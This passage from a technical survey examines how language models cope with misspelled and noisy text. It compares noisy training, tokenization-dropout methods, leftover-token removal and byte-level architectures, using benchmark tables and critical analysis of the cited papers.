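Tao and colleagues measured how much errors disturb tokens and also tested whether training reduces the harm. Their character noise replaces characters with random ones at a fixed rate, so it is cruder than real typing errors.

Researchers trained BERT to produce sentence vectors by rewarding it for giving similar vectors to the two sentences in a pair. In one version, half of the pairs consisted of a sentence and a copy with character noise. When noise replaced 10 percent of the characters in a test, this version kept 59 percent of its score on clean text, while the ordinary version kept 52 percent. Its score on clean text was slightly lower than the ordinary version's. Training on character noise did not make the model more robust to deleted words. A version trained on a mixture of character noise, keyboard slips and deleted words handled character noise equally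 well and stayed robust to deleted words.

Tao and colleagues gave nine ordinary language models extra training on text with character noise, updating only the models' upper layers. With 10 percent of the characters replaced, the average shift in the models' next-token predictions, on the scale described earlier, fell from 0.30 to 0.17. But the shift was also 0.17 for six models whose extra training text had missing words instead of wrong letters. The paper's claim that training builds robustness to a chosen kind of noise therefore holds for its sentence-embedding models but not for its language models.

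Training on text with missing words gives a model no practice with broken tokens, so something more general must have changed in the model. Tao and colleagues don't report any models given the same amount of extra training on clean text, which might have had a similar effect.

A smaller shift is also weak evidence that a model understands misspelled text better, because a model that makes vaguer predictions for all text would shift less too. In a separate experiment, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of trained models on noisy text. The noise measure improved, but the models' accuracy on tasks fell to nearly zero. A learning rate ten times lower prevented this drop, but accuracy on film reviews rose by only 5 to 8 points, and models that were already fairly robust did not improve.

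Accuracy is a better test. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with and without noise in the training examples, to sort news articles into four topics and to judge film reviews. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent as noise replaces more of the characters in the test text.

| Model and task | Training text | No noise | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, news | clean | 67 | 68 | 67 | 62 | 46 |
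| 1.5B, news | noisy | 68 | 65 | 69 | 67 | 59 |
| 1.5B, reviews | clean | 90 | 85 | 79 | 71 | 57 |
| 1.5B, reviews | noisy | 87 | 83 | 77 | 68 | 62 |
| 7B, news | clean | 76 | 78 | 76 | 76 | 61 |
| 7B, news | noisy | 72 | 73 | 73 | 71 | 66 |
| 7B, reviews | clean | 91 | 88 | 83 | 71 | 55 |
| 7B, reviews | noisy | 91 | 89 | 88 | 77 | 74 |

Tao and colleagues emphasize that noisy training raised accuracy at the highest noise level by 13 points (1.5B, news) and 19 points (7B, reviews). They describe clean accuracy as essentially unchanged, which is true in those two cases. In the other two, noisy training lowered clean accuracy by 3 and 4 points and helped only at 30 percent noise, which damages about five out of six five-letter words. At 5 percent noise, the level closest to ordinary typing, it lowered accuracy in three of the four cases.

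### BPE-dropout

Kudo proposed training on varied splits in 2018, together with the Unigram tokenizer. Usually a translation model learns to produce the translation *Y* from the canonical tokenization of the text *X*. With varied splits, the loss is an average over many possible splits *x* of the same text:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(x\mid X)}\,\log P(Y\mid x)$$

In practice, the program draws one random split each time it uses a sentence. Kudo's method can vary the tokens of the translation too. Drawing splits requires a probability for each possible split, which Unigram provides but byte-pair encoding does not.

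*BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) introduced a simple way to vary how byte-pair encoding splits words. At each step, the method lists the merges that fit the current tokens and drops each one with probability *p*. It applies the earliest-learned merge that remains, then makes a new list. It stops when no merges are left after the drop. Setting *p* = 0 gives ordinary byte-pair encoding, while *p* = 1 splits every word into single characters.

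The table shows one possible run on "doctor" with the six merges of the toy tokenizer described earlier.

| Step | Current tokens | Merges that fit | Dropped | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d, o, c, t, o, r | o + r, d + o, c + t | o + r | d + o |
| 2 | do, c, t, o, r | o + r, c + t | none | o + r |
| 3 | do, c, t, or | c + t | none | c + t |
| 4 | do, ct, or | ct + or | ct + or | none |

A dropped merge can return at the next step, as "o + r" does here. In step 4, the tokenizer drops the only merge available, so the word stays in three pieces. With *p* = 0.1, the value that Provilkov and colleagues recommend for most languages, the toy tokenizer would keep "doctor" whole about 73 percent of the time and split it into "do", "ct", and "or" about 9 percent of the time.

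The misspelling "doctro" becomes "do", "ct", "ro", so it shares two tokens with a split of "doctor" that begins "do", "ct". In training data that uses only the canonical tokenization, those tokens would rarely appear in text about doctors. Provilkov and colleagues confirmed that in ordinary byte-pair encoding, common strings of letters seldom appear as separate tokens, because they are merged into longer ones. They also found that after training with BPE-dropout, tokens with similar vectors tended to have similar spellings.

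In the robustness test, about one word in ten had a letter deleted, inserted or replaced. None of the models had trained on misspellings. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Translation | Training | Clean text | Misspelled text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | ordinary | 27.4 | 24.5 | 3.0 |
| English to German | BPE-dropout | 28.0 | 26.0 | 2.0 |
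| German to English | ordinary | 32.7 | 29.7 | 3.0 |
| German to English | BPE-dropout | 34.2 | 32.0 | 2.2 |
| English to French, 4 million sentence pairs | ordinary | 33.4 | 30.3 | 3.1 |
| English to French, 4 million sentence pairs | BPE-dropout | 33.9 | 32.1 | 1.7 |
| English to French, 16 million sentence pairs | ordinary | 34.4 | 31.2 | 3.1 |
| English to French, 16 million sentence pairs | BPE-dropout | 34.8 | 32.9 | 1.9 |

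BPE-dropout reduced the loss from misspelling by 28 to 44 percent, even though every training word was spelled correctly. This is good evidence that part of the harm comes from unfamiliar tokens. The remaining loss is consistent with wrong letters also doing harm themselves. However, these were small translation models, and Peters and Martins later found that larger ones were much more robust without such training.

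The method has drawbacks. It makes sentences about 1.25 times as long during training, and a model trained with a high *p* cannot translate normally tokenized text. With 16 million sentence pairs, varying the splits of both the original and the translation lowered the score on clean text from 34.4 to 33.7, so Provilkov and colleagues advise varying only the original when there is plenty of data.

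BPE-dropout doesn't work with WordPiece, which has no merges to drop. *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) does the equivalent for BERT's tokenizer by randomly ignoring vocabulary entries during the search for the longest match.

### StochasTok and uniform sampling

Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *StochasTok*, split some of the tokens that a tokenizer produces. Their program picks a token at random and replaces it with two shorter tokens that spell the same string, or leaves it alone if no suitable pair exists. It repeats this a set number of times, by default a tenth of the number of tokens in the text. The method works with any tokenizer and uses only tokens already in the vocabulary, so it also suits a model that has finished its main training.

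Sims and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model with StochasTok and then fine-tuned it on word games, such as finding the option with the most "n"s. It quickly became almost perfect at these games, while models trained with ordinary splits or BPE-dropout did not. A short period of extra training with StochasTok also helped models originally trained on ordinary splits. The games test knowledge of the letters in correctly spelled words, and Sims and colleagues leave robustness to spelling mistakes for future work.

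Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, point out that StochasTok cannot produce every split and favours some over others. For example, their sample vocabulary would allow "revolution" to become "re", "vol", "ution". StochasTok can't get there by cutting one token in two at a time, because neither "revol" nor "volution" is a token. They propose two replacements:

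- **StochasTok-uni** decides how many cuts each token receives, then chooses with equal probability among all the ways to make that many cuts in it.
- **Uniform-K** chooses with equal probability among all splits of the whole text that have a given number of cuts. Its tokens can also run across the boundaries of the original ones.

Steger and colleagues tested varied splits at three stages of a model's development: pre-training, fine-tuning and prompting.

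**Pre-training.** Steger and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter models from scratch, with ordinary splits or with StochasTok. With half as many random splits as there were tokens, accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by 2 to 5 points when the test used ordinary tokens, but rose by 3 to 11 points when the test also used random splits. Sims and colleagues had found no loss on ordinary benchmarks, but they used only a fifth as many splits. Part of the loss may come from the form of the test, which compares the probabilities of normally tokenized answers. A model trained to produce several splits of the same word divides its probability among them. Steger and colleagues therefore suggest varying only the input during fine-tuning and tokenizing the answers normally.

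**Fine-tuning** with random splits gave the clearest gains. After ordinary fine-tuning on the word games, a one-billion-parameter Llama model answered 94.0 percent of the questions correctly, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 points when the questions had random splits. With a small number of random splits in the fine-tuning data, the fall was 11.7 points for StochasTok, 8.8 for StochasTok-uni and 4.8 for Uniform-K. With five times as many, it was less than a point for all three.

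The differences were larger when a program searched for the most damaging split of each question. Under this search, accuracy fell to 6.1 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and to 69.6 percent with Uniform-K fine-tuning. The new methods seem to do better because they reach more splits, since a further experiment found no significant improvement from making splits equally probable without adding new ones. BPE-dropout also made the model more robust, but the number of cuts it makes is hard to control. At *p* = 0.25, it made from 0 to 14 cuts in the same sentence.

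Varied token splits in a prompt's solved examples can improve accuracy without changing the model's parameters. With ten solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B answered 70.3 percent of randomly split word-game questions correctly when the examples were split normally and 81.8 percent when they were split with StochasTok. On six ordinary benchmarks, StochasTok examples raised scores by 0.5 to 2.7 points. The method used to sample the splits made little difference.

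All these tests used correctly spelled text. They show that a model can learn to tolerate unusual token splits, but that is only part of what it needs to read a misspelled word.

### Varied splits on misspelled questions

Steger and colleagues did run one test with misspellings, giving their 50-million-parameter models the questions from TokSuite, the test by Altıntaş and colleagues. The table shows percent accuracy with ordinary tokenization, both overall and for the kinds of question where accuracy rose or fell most. It omits a few of those kinds that are unrelated to respelling.

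| Kind of question | Ordinary training | StochasTok training |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring-key errors | 29.3 | 41.5 |
| Historical spellings | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| Contractions | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| Abbreviations | 37.8 | 27.0 |
| Web search queries | 35.1 | 24.3 |
| Colloquial variants | 42.5 | 35.0 |
| All questions | 37.5 | 36.2 |

The large improvement on keyboard errors rests on very few questions. The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 questions, of which the model answered 17 correctly instead of 12. By the same reasoning, it correctly answered 17 contraction questions instead of 24, and 10 of 37 abbreviation questions instead of 14. With dozens of categories this small, chance alone will move some scores by several questions, and these three changes are among the largest.

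The models were also too weak for the test, which works only if a model can answer most of the unaltered questions. A model that gets little more than a third right probably makes most of its mistakes for reasons other than spelling. Steger and colleagues don't list its accuracy on the unaltered questions, so readers can't calculate how much accuracy it lost to keyboard errors.

If the losses on contractions, abbreviations and search queries are real, they are a serious drawback, because people write these far more often than they hit a wrong key. The losses may occur because random splits give a small model less practice on the normal tokens of such text. A larger model with more training data might not have this problem, but the experiment cannot show that.

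When Steger and colleagues also split the test questions at random, StochasTok training raised the overall score from 29.7 to 35.4 percent, with gains on scanning errors and several other kinds of misspelling. This again shows tolerance of odd splits, since an ordinary tokenizer would not split the text that way.

### Removing leftover tokens

Varied splits give a model more practice with rare tokens. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead removes some of those tokens. It removes the intermediate tokens left over from byte-pair encoding, described earlier, like "ctor" in the toy tokenizer. The Qwen models' tokenizer, for example, contains "includ", a step towards "include", "includes" and "including".

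LiteToken finds such tokens by calculating

$$R=\frac{F_1}{F_1+F_2}$$

where $F_1$ is the number of times the token appears by itself in a large sample of text, and $F_2$ is the number of times it appears inside longer tokens built from it. A low value suggests a leftover, but useful pieces such as "re" can also score low. LiteToken therefore checks which tokens occur next to each candidate. "Re" can precede many different tokens, while "includ" has only a few likely successors, so LiteToken keeps "re" and removes "includ". By this test, between 4 and 10 percent of the English tokens in six major tokenizers are leftovers.

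When the tokenizer produces a leftover, LiteToken undoes the merges that built it and merges the pieces again without leftovers. For example, the split of "corruptions" changes from "cor" and "ruptions" to "corruption" and "s". The language model needs no retraining, and LiteToken also prevents the model from generating leftovers.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 10,000 questions, each with one change designed to produce a leftover piece. For example, "asssembly" splits into "ass" and "sembly". The table gives F1 scores, and the clean scores are calculated from the reported losses.

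| Model | Tokenizer | Clean | Altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | original | 81.44 | 79.66 | 1.78 |
| Qwen3 8B | LiteToken | 80.98 | 80.16 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 32B | original | 84.10 | 83.12 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 32B | LiteToken | 83.59 | 83.30 | 0.29 |

Altering the questions lowered scores only slightly, even though every change targeted a weakness of the tokenizer. LiteToken more than halved that loss, but the benefit for everyday text should be smaller still, because ordinary typos often produce no leftover token. Much of the apparent gain also comes from lower scores on clean questions. The larger model's loss shrank by 0.69 points, but its score on altered questions rose by only 0.18. Scores on standard benchmarks also fell in almost every case, usually by a few tenths of a point.

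### Do these methods reach sound-based respellings?

Le and colleagues tested noisy training on respellings that people had written, many of which keep the sound of the word. They used adversarial training, in which a program alters texts to fool a model and the successful alterations become training examples with the correct labels. Their BERT classifiers trained on equal numbers of ordinary and respelled texts. The respellings came from 34 million news comments, separate from the text used to build ANTHRO, their collection of variants. The table shows how often respellings from ANTHRO made a classifier accept a harmful text as harmless after this training.

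| Task | Ordinary BERT | BERT on cleaned text | BERT with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 72% | 65% | 41% |
| Hate speech | 82% | 64% | 30% |
| Cyberbullying | 71% | 60% | 35% |

Adversarial training helped far more than the three cleaning steps described earlier. It helped less when the attack could also use TextBugger's artificial typos. In that case, it lowered the attack's success rate from 82 to 72 percent on toxic comments and from 88 to 67 percent on cyberbullying.

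The test doesn't show that the classifiers learned to connect spellings by sound. They may have learned many of the test's spellings one by one, because the training comments are apparently the same ones in which Le and colleagues had found more than half of ANTHRO's offensive variants. ANTHRO also contains many stretched words and inserted symbols, so the training may have helped less with strictly phonetic spellings like "nite".

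Training on random character noise is unlikely to help a model recognize "nite" as "night", because random changes will almost never delete the "g" and "h" and also add a final "e". The training data would need to include actual respellings.

Varied splits can teach a model that "ni" and "ght" together mean "night", but no split of "night" contains the "te" of "nite". They should help more with "republikan", which keeps most of the letters of "republican" in place. Provilkov, Sims, Steger and their colleagues did not test phonetic respellings as a separate group. The closest evidence is the improvement on historical spellings in TokSuite, since old forms such as "capitall" usually keep the word's sound. That improvement is about six questions.

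A program that generates respellings from sounds, such as Bi-Phone, could supply large amounts of noisy training text, but Gupta and colleagues used Bi-Phone's misspellings only to test models.

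## Do models that read characters or bytes avoid the problem?

Some models read single characters or bytes, so they have no multi-letter tokens for a misspelling to break. For unaccented English letters, characters and bytes are equivalent because UTF-8 stores each letter as one byte. The word "doctor" is the byte sequence 100, 111, 99, 116, 111, 114, and "doctro" is 100, 111, 99, 116, 114, 111. The misspelling swaps only the last two numbers, whereas Llama 3.2's tokenizer replaces its one token for "doctor" with three different ones.

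A wrong letter therefore does not change the word's other units. The four typos in the earlier film review change only 4 of 88 bytes but cause 8 token edits in BERT's tokenizer.

### What long sequences cost

Models that read bytes have to process longer sequences. The same line is 88 bytes but only 13 BERT tokens, a ratio of 6.8. That ratio is high because the line consists almost entirely of common words. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's tokens average 4.4 bytes, so a typical text has a little over four times as many bytes as tokens. Most Chinese characters and Hindi letters take three bytes each, which lengthens those texts further.

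Nearly all current language models are Transformers, networks that alternate attention with feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers process each position separately, so reading the line as 88 bytes instead of 13 tokens takes them 6.8 times as much computation. Attention compares positions with each other, so the number of pairs grows 46 times, from 13 × 13 = 169 to 88 × 88 = 7,744. In large models the feed-forward layers do most of the computing, so the total increase is closer to 6.8 times. A model that writes one byte at a time also needs 88 steps to produce the line instead of 13.

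### Building word vectors from letters

One early design avoided long sequences by keeping whole words as its units and computing each word's vector from its letters. This is CharacterBERT, which El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020), in *CharacterBERT*, made by replacing BERT's embedding table with a small network:

1. The network looks up a vector of 16 values for each character, up to 50 characters per word.
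2. It slides 2,048 filters along the word. Each filter covers between one and seven neighbouring characters and gives every such stretch a score.
3. For each filter, it keeps only the highest score from anywhere in the word.
4. Further layers turn the 2,048 scores into a vector of 768 values, the size BERT uses.

A filter three letters wide covers "doc", "oct", "cto" and "tor" in "doctor", and "doc", "oct", "ctr" and "tro" in "doctro". A filter that responds most strongly to "doc" gives both words the same score, so the two vectors can be similar even if the misspelling never appeared in the training data.

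El Boukkouri and colleagues trained a BERT and a CharacterBERT on the same general and medical texts, then had both decide whether one clinical sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used a program to misspell words by deleting, adding or replacing a character or by swapping two. CharacterBERT led by less than 1 F1 point on clean text and by about 5 when 40 percent of the test words were misspelled. When the training examples also contained misspellings, both models handled them better and CharacterBERT stayed ahead.

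The comparison was fairer than most because the two models had the same training, but BERT kept a vocabulary built from general text. That vocabulary splits "paracetamol" into "para", "ce", "tam" and "ol", so BERT was working with fragments even when the word was spelled correctly. A medical vocabulary might have narrowed the gap between the two models.

CharacterBERT took 55 hours to train, compared with 26.5 for BERT, although the finished models ran at similar speeds. Much of the extra time came from predicting hidden words during training. BERT predicts hidden tokens from its vocabulary, but CharacterBERT has no token vocabulary, so it had to choose among the 100,000 most common words. It can read any spelling but cannot predict a word missing from that list. It also needs to know where words begin and end, so a missing space would give it one long, unfamiliar word.

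### Characters and bytes without word boundaries

CANINE, a model that Clark and colleagues at Google introduced a year later, reads a plain sequence of characters and shortens it inside the network. As Pagnoni and colleagues describe it, a small Transformer first adds information from neighbouring characters to each character's vector. The model then combines neighbouring vectors at fixed intervals, and a deep Transformer processes the shorter sequence. With an interval of four, the 88 characters of the film review would become 22 positions. CANINE did better than multilingual BERT on multilingual tasks. In the comparison of sentence vectors described earlier, it also kept more of its score under character errors than three subword models did.

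Google's ByT5 passes every byte through the whole network without shortening the sequence, so it takes a lot of computation to run. Pagnoni and colleagues say it is more robust to noise and matches subword models with a quarter of the training data. In the TokSuite results, however, the model with ByT5's tokenizer lost nearly as much accuracy on noisy English text as the average model. Altıntaş and colleagues observe that tokenizers with small units split noisy text more consistently, but that consistency was evidently not enough to prevent this loss.

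Plain byte models have improved since. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte and subword models with up to 3 billion parameters. The byte models predicted text better and scored higher on standard text benchmarks than subword models of the same size, but the subword models always predicted text better when both kinds were trained with the same amount of compute.

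Most of the byte models' advantage at equal size seems to come from the extra computation that longer sequences require. When Wang and colleagues passed text through the subword models' layers four times, most of the gap in prediction closed. The byte models also had two training aids that the ordinary subword models lacked: a first phase in which the model handled bytes in groups of four, and extra vectors for short strings of bytes.

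These comparisons measure prediction in bits per byte, the model's total loss on a text divided by the text's length in bytes. Lower is better. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that the measure is not neutral between tokenizers, because even untrained models get different scores. A model that gives every token in a vocabulary of size *V* the same probability scores

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}\times\log_2 V$$

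An untrained byte model has 256 possible units and one unit per byte, so it scores 8 bits per byte. Wang and colleagues' subword vocabulary has 49,152 entries, so an untrained subword model scores about 15.6 bits per token, or 3.9 bits per byte if a token averages four bytes. Lower scores are better, so any head start favours the subword models and cannot explain why the byte models scored better at equal size. But a better score is only weak evidence of higher accuracy. Across 85 models that differed mainly in their tokenizers, Schaeffer and Koyejo found only weak correlations between bits per byte and scores on four benchmarks.

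### Grouping bytes as the model reads

Most recent byte-level models collect bytes into groups, called patches, and run their largest network once per patch. A patch does a token's job without coming from a fixed list. In the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Pagnoni and colleagues built at Meta, a separate small language model decides where patches begin. It estimates how uncertain the next byte is, using the entropy

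$$H(x_i)=-\sum_{v}p(x_i=v\mid x_{<i})\,\log p(x_i=v\mid x_{<i})$$

where the sum runs over all possible bytes *v*. The entropy is near zero if one byte is almost certain and high if many are plausible. In a sentence about *Game of Thrones*, "G" is hard to predict at the start of "George R.R. Martin", and so is the "e" after it. From there the name is nearly certain. BLT makes "G" one patch and the rest of the name another. The full procedure is:

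1. The small model computes the entropy at each byte, and a new patch starts where the entropy passes a threshold or rises sharply.
2. A light encoder combines the bytes of each patch into one vector.
3. The main Transformer processes these vectors, one step per patch.
4. A light decoder uses the results to predict the next bytes one by one.

The largest version of BLT has 8 billion parameters, with one layer in the encoder, six in the decoder and 32 in the main Transformer. Patches average about 4.5 bytes, so the main Transformer takes about as many steps as it would with Llama 3's tokens. Pagnoni and colleagues trained BLT and a model that uses Llama 3's tokenizer with the same amount of compute. On seven benchmarks, BLT averaged 61.1 and the other model averaged 60.0. Patches of eight bytes would cut the computation needed to run the model by nearly half.

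In BLT, a typo can still affect more than its own byte. The encoder adds vectors for the strings of three to eight bytes that end at each position, so one wrong letter changes the input at up to eight positions. An unexpected letter probably also makes the next byte harder to predict, which can create extra patches. The encoder and decoder still have all the letters, whereas a subword model receives only token numbers.

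H-Net (2025) learns where to place its boundaries along with the rest of its training and needs no separate entropy model. Bolmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, starts from an already trained subword model, Olmo 3 7B. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) kept that model's main Transformer and added small networks that read and write bytes. These networks first learned to imitate the subword model, including where its tokenizer cuts. The researchers then trained the whole model on bytes. The conversion took less than 1 percent of a typical pretraining budget.

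The table compares Bolmo with Olmo 3 and with three byte-level models trained from scratch. The scores are percentages averaged over several tests. The character tests cover tasks such as spelling words and swapping letters.

| Model | Characters | Mathematics | Science questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolmo 7B | 75.1 | 48.9 | 65.5 | 70.9 |
| TFree-Hat 7B | 47.9 | 35.8 | 62.1 | 71.3 |
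| EvaByte 6.5B | 47.3 | 27.0 | 54.0 | 41.4 |
| BLT 7B | 49.3 | 15.7 | 49.0 | 68.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B (subwords) | 56.0 | 55.3 | 66.3 | 72.4 |

Bolmo comes close to Olmo 3 on most subjects and far exceeds it on character skills, though its training data included examples written to teach those skills. The other three byte-level models do worse than Olmo 3 even on character skills. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that Olmo 3 probably trained on much more text and learned its tokens' spellings that way.

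Bolmo's design may limit how much reading bytes helps it with misspelled words. Its boundaries imitate a subword tokenizer's, so it would probably still split "doctro" into pieces that don't match those of "doctor". It also adds the old vector of the longest token ending at each byte to that byte, and a typo changes which token that is. The main tests of Bolmo measure knowledge of spelling rather than performance on misspelled text, so they don't show how much these design choices matter.

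### Results on noisy text

Pagnoni and colleagues tested BLT on damaged text using HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. They compared it with a Llama 3 model trained on the same data (1 trillion tokens) and with Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on about 16 times as much. All three models have 8 billion parameters. They damaged the passage, the continuations or both, and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy in percent.

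| Text | Llama 3, same data | Llama 3.1, 16 times the data | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| 10% of characters deleted | 53.8 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| 20% of characters repeated | 57.0 | 61.5 | 66.6 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 76.5 | 77.3 |
| All capitals, spaces between letters | 45.6 | 61.3 | 57.9 |

BLT did better than the Llama 3 model on every kind of damage, by about 8 points on average. Against Llama 3.1 it was ahead on four of the five, usually by less than a point. (The paper gives both models an average of 64.3, but BLT's five scores average 65.1.)

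Only the deletions and repetitions resemble spelling errors. Deleting characters lowered BLT's score by 22.4 points and the Llama 3 model's by 25.3, so reading bytes avoided only about a ninth of the loss. Deletion removes information, which a byte model can recover only from context. BLT had a much clearer advantage on repeated letters, as in "niiiight", which leave all the original letters in place. Its score fell by 14.0 points and the Llama 3 model's by 22.1.

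BLT improved on the Llama 3 model far more in spelling than in robustness. In one test, it spelled out 99.9 percent of words correctly, compared with 1.1 percent for the Llama 3 model. A model can therefore have nearly perfect access to the letters and still score more than 20 points lower when some of them are missing.

*Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) describes a later model that groups bytes and tests it with the same five kinds of damage. It reports that the model was more robust than models like Llama 3.2, including to typos. Random capitals and all-capital text make up much of the average across the five kinds, so a model with a high score may still read misspellings poorly.

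### Adding spelling to subword vectors

A compromise is to keep the tokenizer and put the letters into the tokens' vectors. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, mentioned earlier, averages the usual vector with a spelling vector:

$$e_{\text{bee}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(e_{\text{token}}+\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{16}R_i\,e_{b_i}\right)$$

Here $e_{b_i}$ is a learned vector for the byte at position *i*, $R_i$ rotates it by an amount that depends on the position, and α keeps the two parts at a similar size. Without the rotation, "ct" and "tc" would get the same spelling vector. The sequence stays the same length, and the extra computation is negligible.

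In models with 40 to 800 million parameters, the new vectors improved prediction as much as about 8 percent more training compute would have. The largest model's accuracy rose from 12.6 to 27.4 percent at counting a letter in a word and from 10.3 to 16.2 percent at naming the letter in a given position, but it never reversed a word correctly.

Much of the improvement in prediction has little to do with spelling, though. When the researchers gave each token the spelling of another random token, the loss still fell from 2.912 to 2.901, about three quarters of the drop to 2.897 with the correct spellings. They do not report a test on misspelled text. In principle, the vectors for "do", "ct" and "ro" now contain the letters of "doctor", but letter positions are counted from the start of each token, so the model still has to work out that the "r" comes fifth.

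*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) goes a step further and replaces the embedding table with vectors built from each token's bytes, again without lengthening the sequence.

Training can also make a subword model represent letters. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*, reserved 16 values in the model's internal vectors for each letter of a token. During training, they copied these values from one word to another. For example, if they replace the values for the "c" in "abc" with those for the "d" in "def", a model reversing "abc" should answer "dba". Training penalizes any other answer, so the model learns to store each letter in its assigned place.

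Their tests help explain why reading characters is not a complete solution. Character-level models were best at reversing strings, unscrambling words and correcting single misspelled words. Subword models did better at correcting words in context, and those with the letter training did best. The letters of a misspelled word narrow down the possible corrections, but choosing between them requires understanding the sentence. For example, "actuall" should become "actual" in "the actuall name" and "actually" in "was actuall happy".

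### Sound, homophones and look-alikes

Bytes encode written characters, so they are no closer to pronunciation than tokens are. The table shows five spellings of "night" or a word that sounds like it.

| Spelling | Bytes | Byte edits from "night" |
|---|---|---|
| night | 110, 105, 103, 104, 116 | 0 |
| nigth | 110, 105, 103, 116, 104 | 2 |
| nite | 110, 105, 116, 101 | 3 |
| nіght (Cyrillic "і") | 110, 209, 150, 103, 104, 116 | 2 |
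| knight | 107, 110, 105, 103, 104, 116 | 1 |

A byte model has to learn from examples that "ite" and "ight" can sound the same. It also has to learn that the Cyrillic "і" looks like the Latin "i", because the Cyrillic letter is encoded as bytes 209 and 150 and the Latin letter as byte 105. In Chinese, replacing 里程 ("mileage") with the similar-sounding 历程 ("course of events") changes all three bytes of the first character. Conversely, "knight" differs from "night" by only one byte but is a different word.

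Few tests of byte models involve sound. On Gupta and colleagues' phonetic misspellings, ByT5 lost about five points and the subword model mT5 about seven. Pagnoni and colleagues also tested BLT on converting words to phonemes. It scored 13.0 percent, compared with 11.8 for the Llama 3 model trained on the same data and 18.9 for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1's additional training text evidently helped much more than BLT's access to the letters. None of the noise tests on BLT used respellings that keep a word's sound.

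The closest test on text spelled by ear uses North African Arabic written in Latin letters, which has no standard spelling. "Why" can be "wa3lach" or "3alach", where the digit 3 stands for an Arabic consonant. Riabi, Sagot and Seddah (2021), in *Can Character-based Language Models Improve Downstream Task Performance*, trained a CharacterBERT on just 99,000 such sentences. The model labelled 81.2 percent of words with the right part of speech. Multilingual BERT, trained on 104 languages, labelled 80.5 percent correctly, or 84.6 percent after extra training on the same sentences.

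The letter-based model learned a lot from little text, but it did not beat a subword model that had seen the same spellings. The test set had only 140 sentences, so even the three-point difference is uncertain. Riabi and colleagues found something similar in French social media posts. Their CharacterBERT, trained on 1 percent of a large text collection, labelled 95.2 percent of words correctly, and a subword model trained on 2.4 percent of the collection labelled 95.1 percent correctly. The small amount of data therefore did not hurt either design much.

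### Why most models still use subwords

According to Minixhofer and colleagues, all leading language models still used subwords at the end of 2025, even though several papers had reported byte-level models that were as good or better for the same compute. They attribute this to how such papers usually compare models, with both trained from scratch under identical conditions, while the best subword models also benefit from constant improvements in data, design and later training. A byte-level project would have to repeat all that work. Converting a finished subword model to read bytes, as they did with Bolmo, avoids most of it. They also added Olmo 3's later training in following instructions to Bolmo by simple arithmetic on the parameters, which raised Bolmo's score on one test from 31.1 to 67.4 percent.

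Speed is another obstacle, though a shrinking one. Bolmo writes about 125 bytes per second and Olmo 3 about 150. Bolmo takes about 1 second to process a 72,000-byte prompt, and Olmo 3 takes about 0.8. Bolmo would overtake Olmo 3 if its patches averaged 6.6 bytes, but longer patches lower its accuracy somewhat. These figures are for one request at a time. Serving many requests together, as companies do, is harder with patches because the same number of bytes can make a different number of patches in each request.

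Byte models without patches might also become faster. Many bytes are easy to predict, so a small model can propose several for the large model to check in a single pass. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, the large byte model accepted about 9.5 bytes per pass, the same as the subword model. This would reduce the number of slow steps needed to generate text, but the model would still process every byte. Subwords also still made better use of a fixed training budget.

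Spelling errors alone give developers little reason to accept these drawbacks. In the HellaSwag tests, Llama 3.1's larger training set raised its average on damaged text from 56.9 to 64.3 percent, nearly as much as BLT gained by reading bytes. More data also improves a model in many other ways and requires no new design. The case for bytes is stronger where spelling matters, as in word games and computer code, and in languages that subword tokenizers handle badly. For example, BLT scored 12.7 when translating from Bengali into English, while the Llama 3 model trained on the same data scored 4.7.
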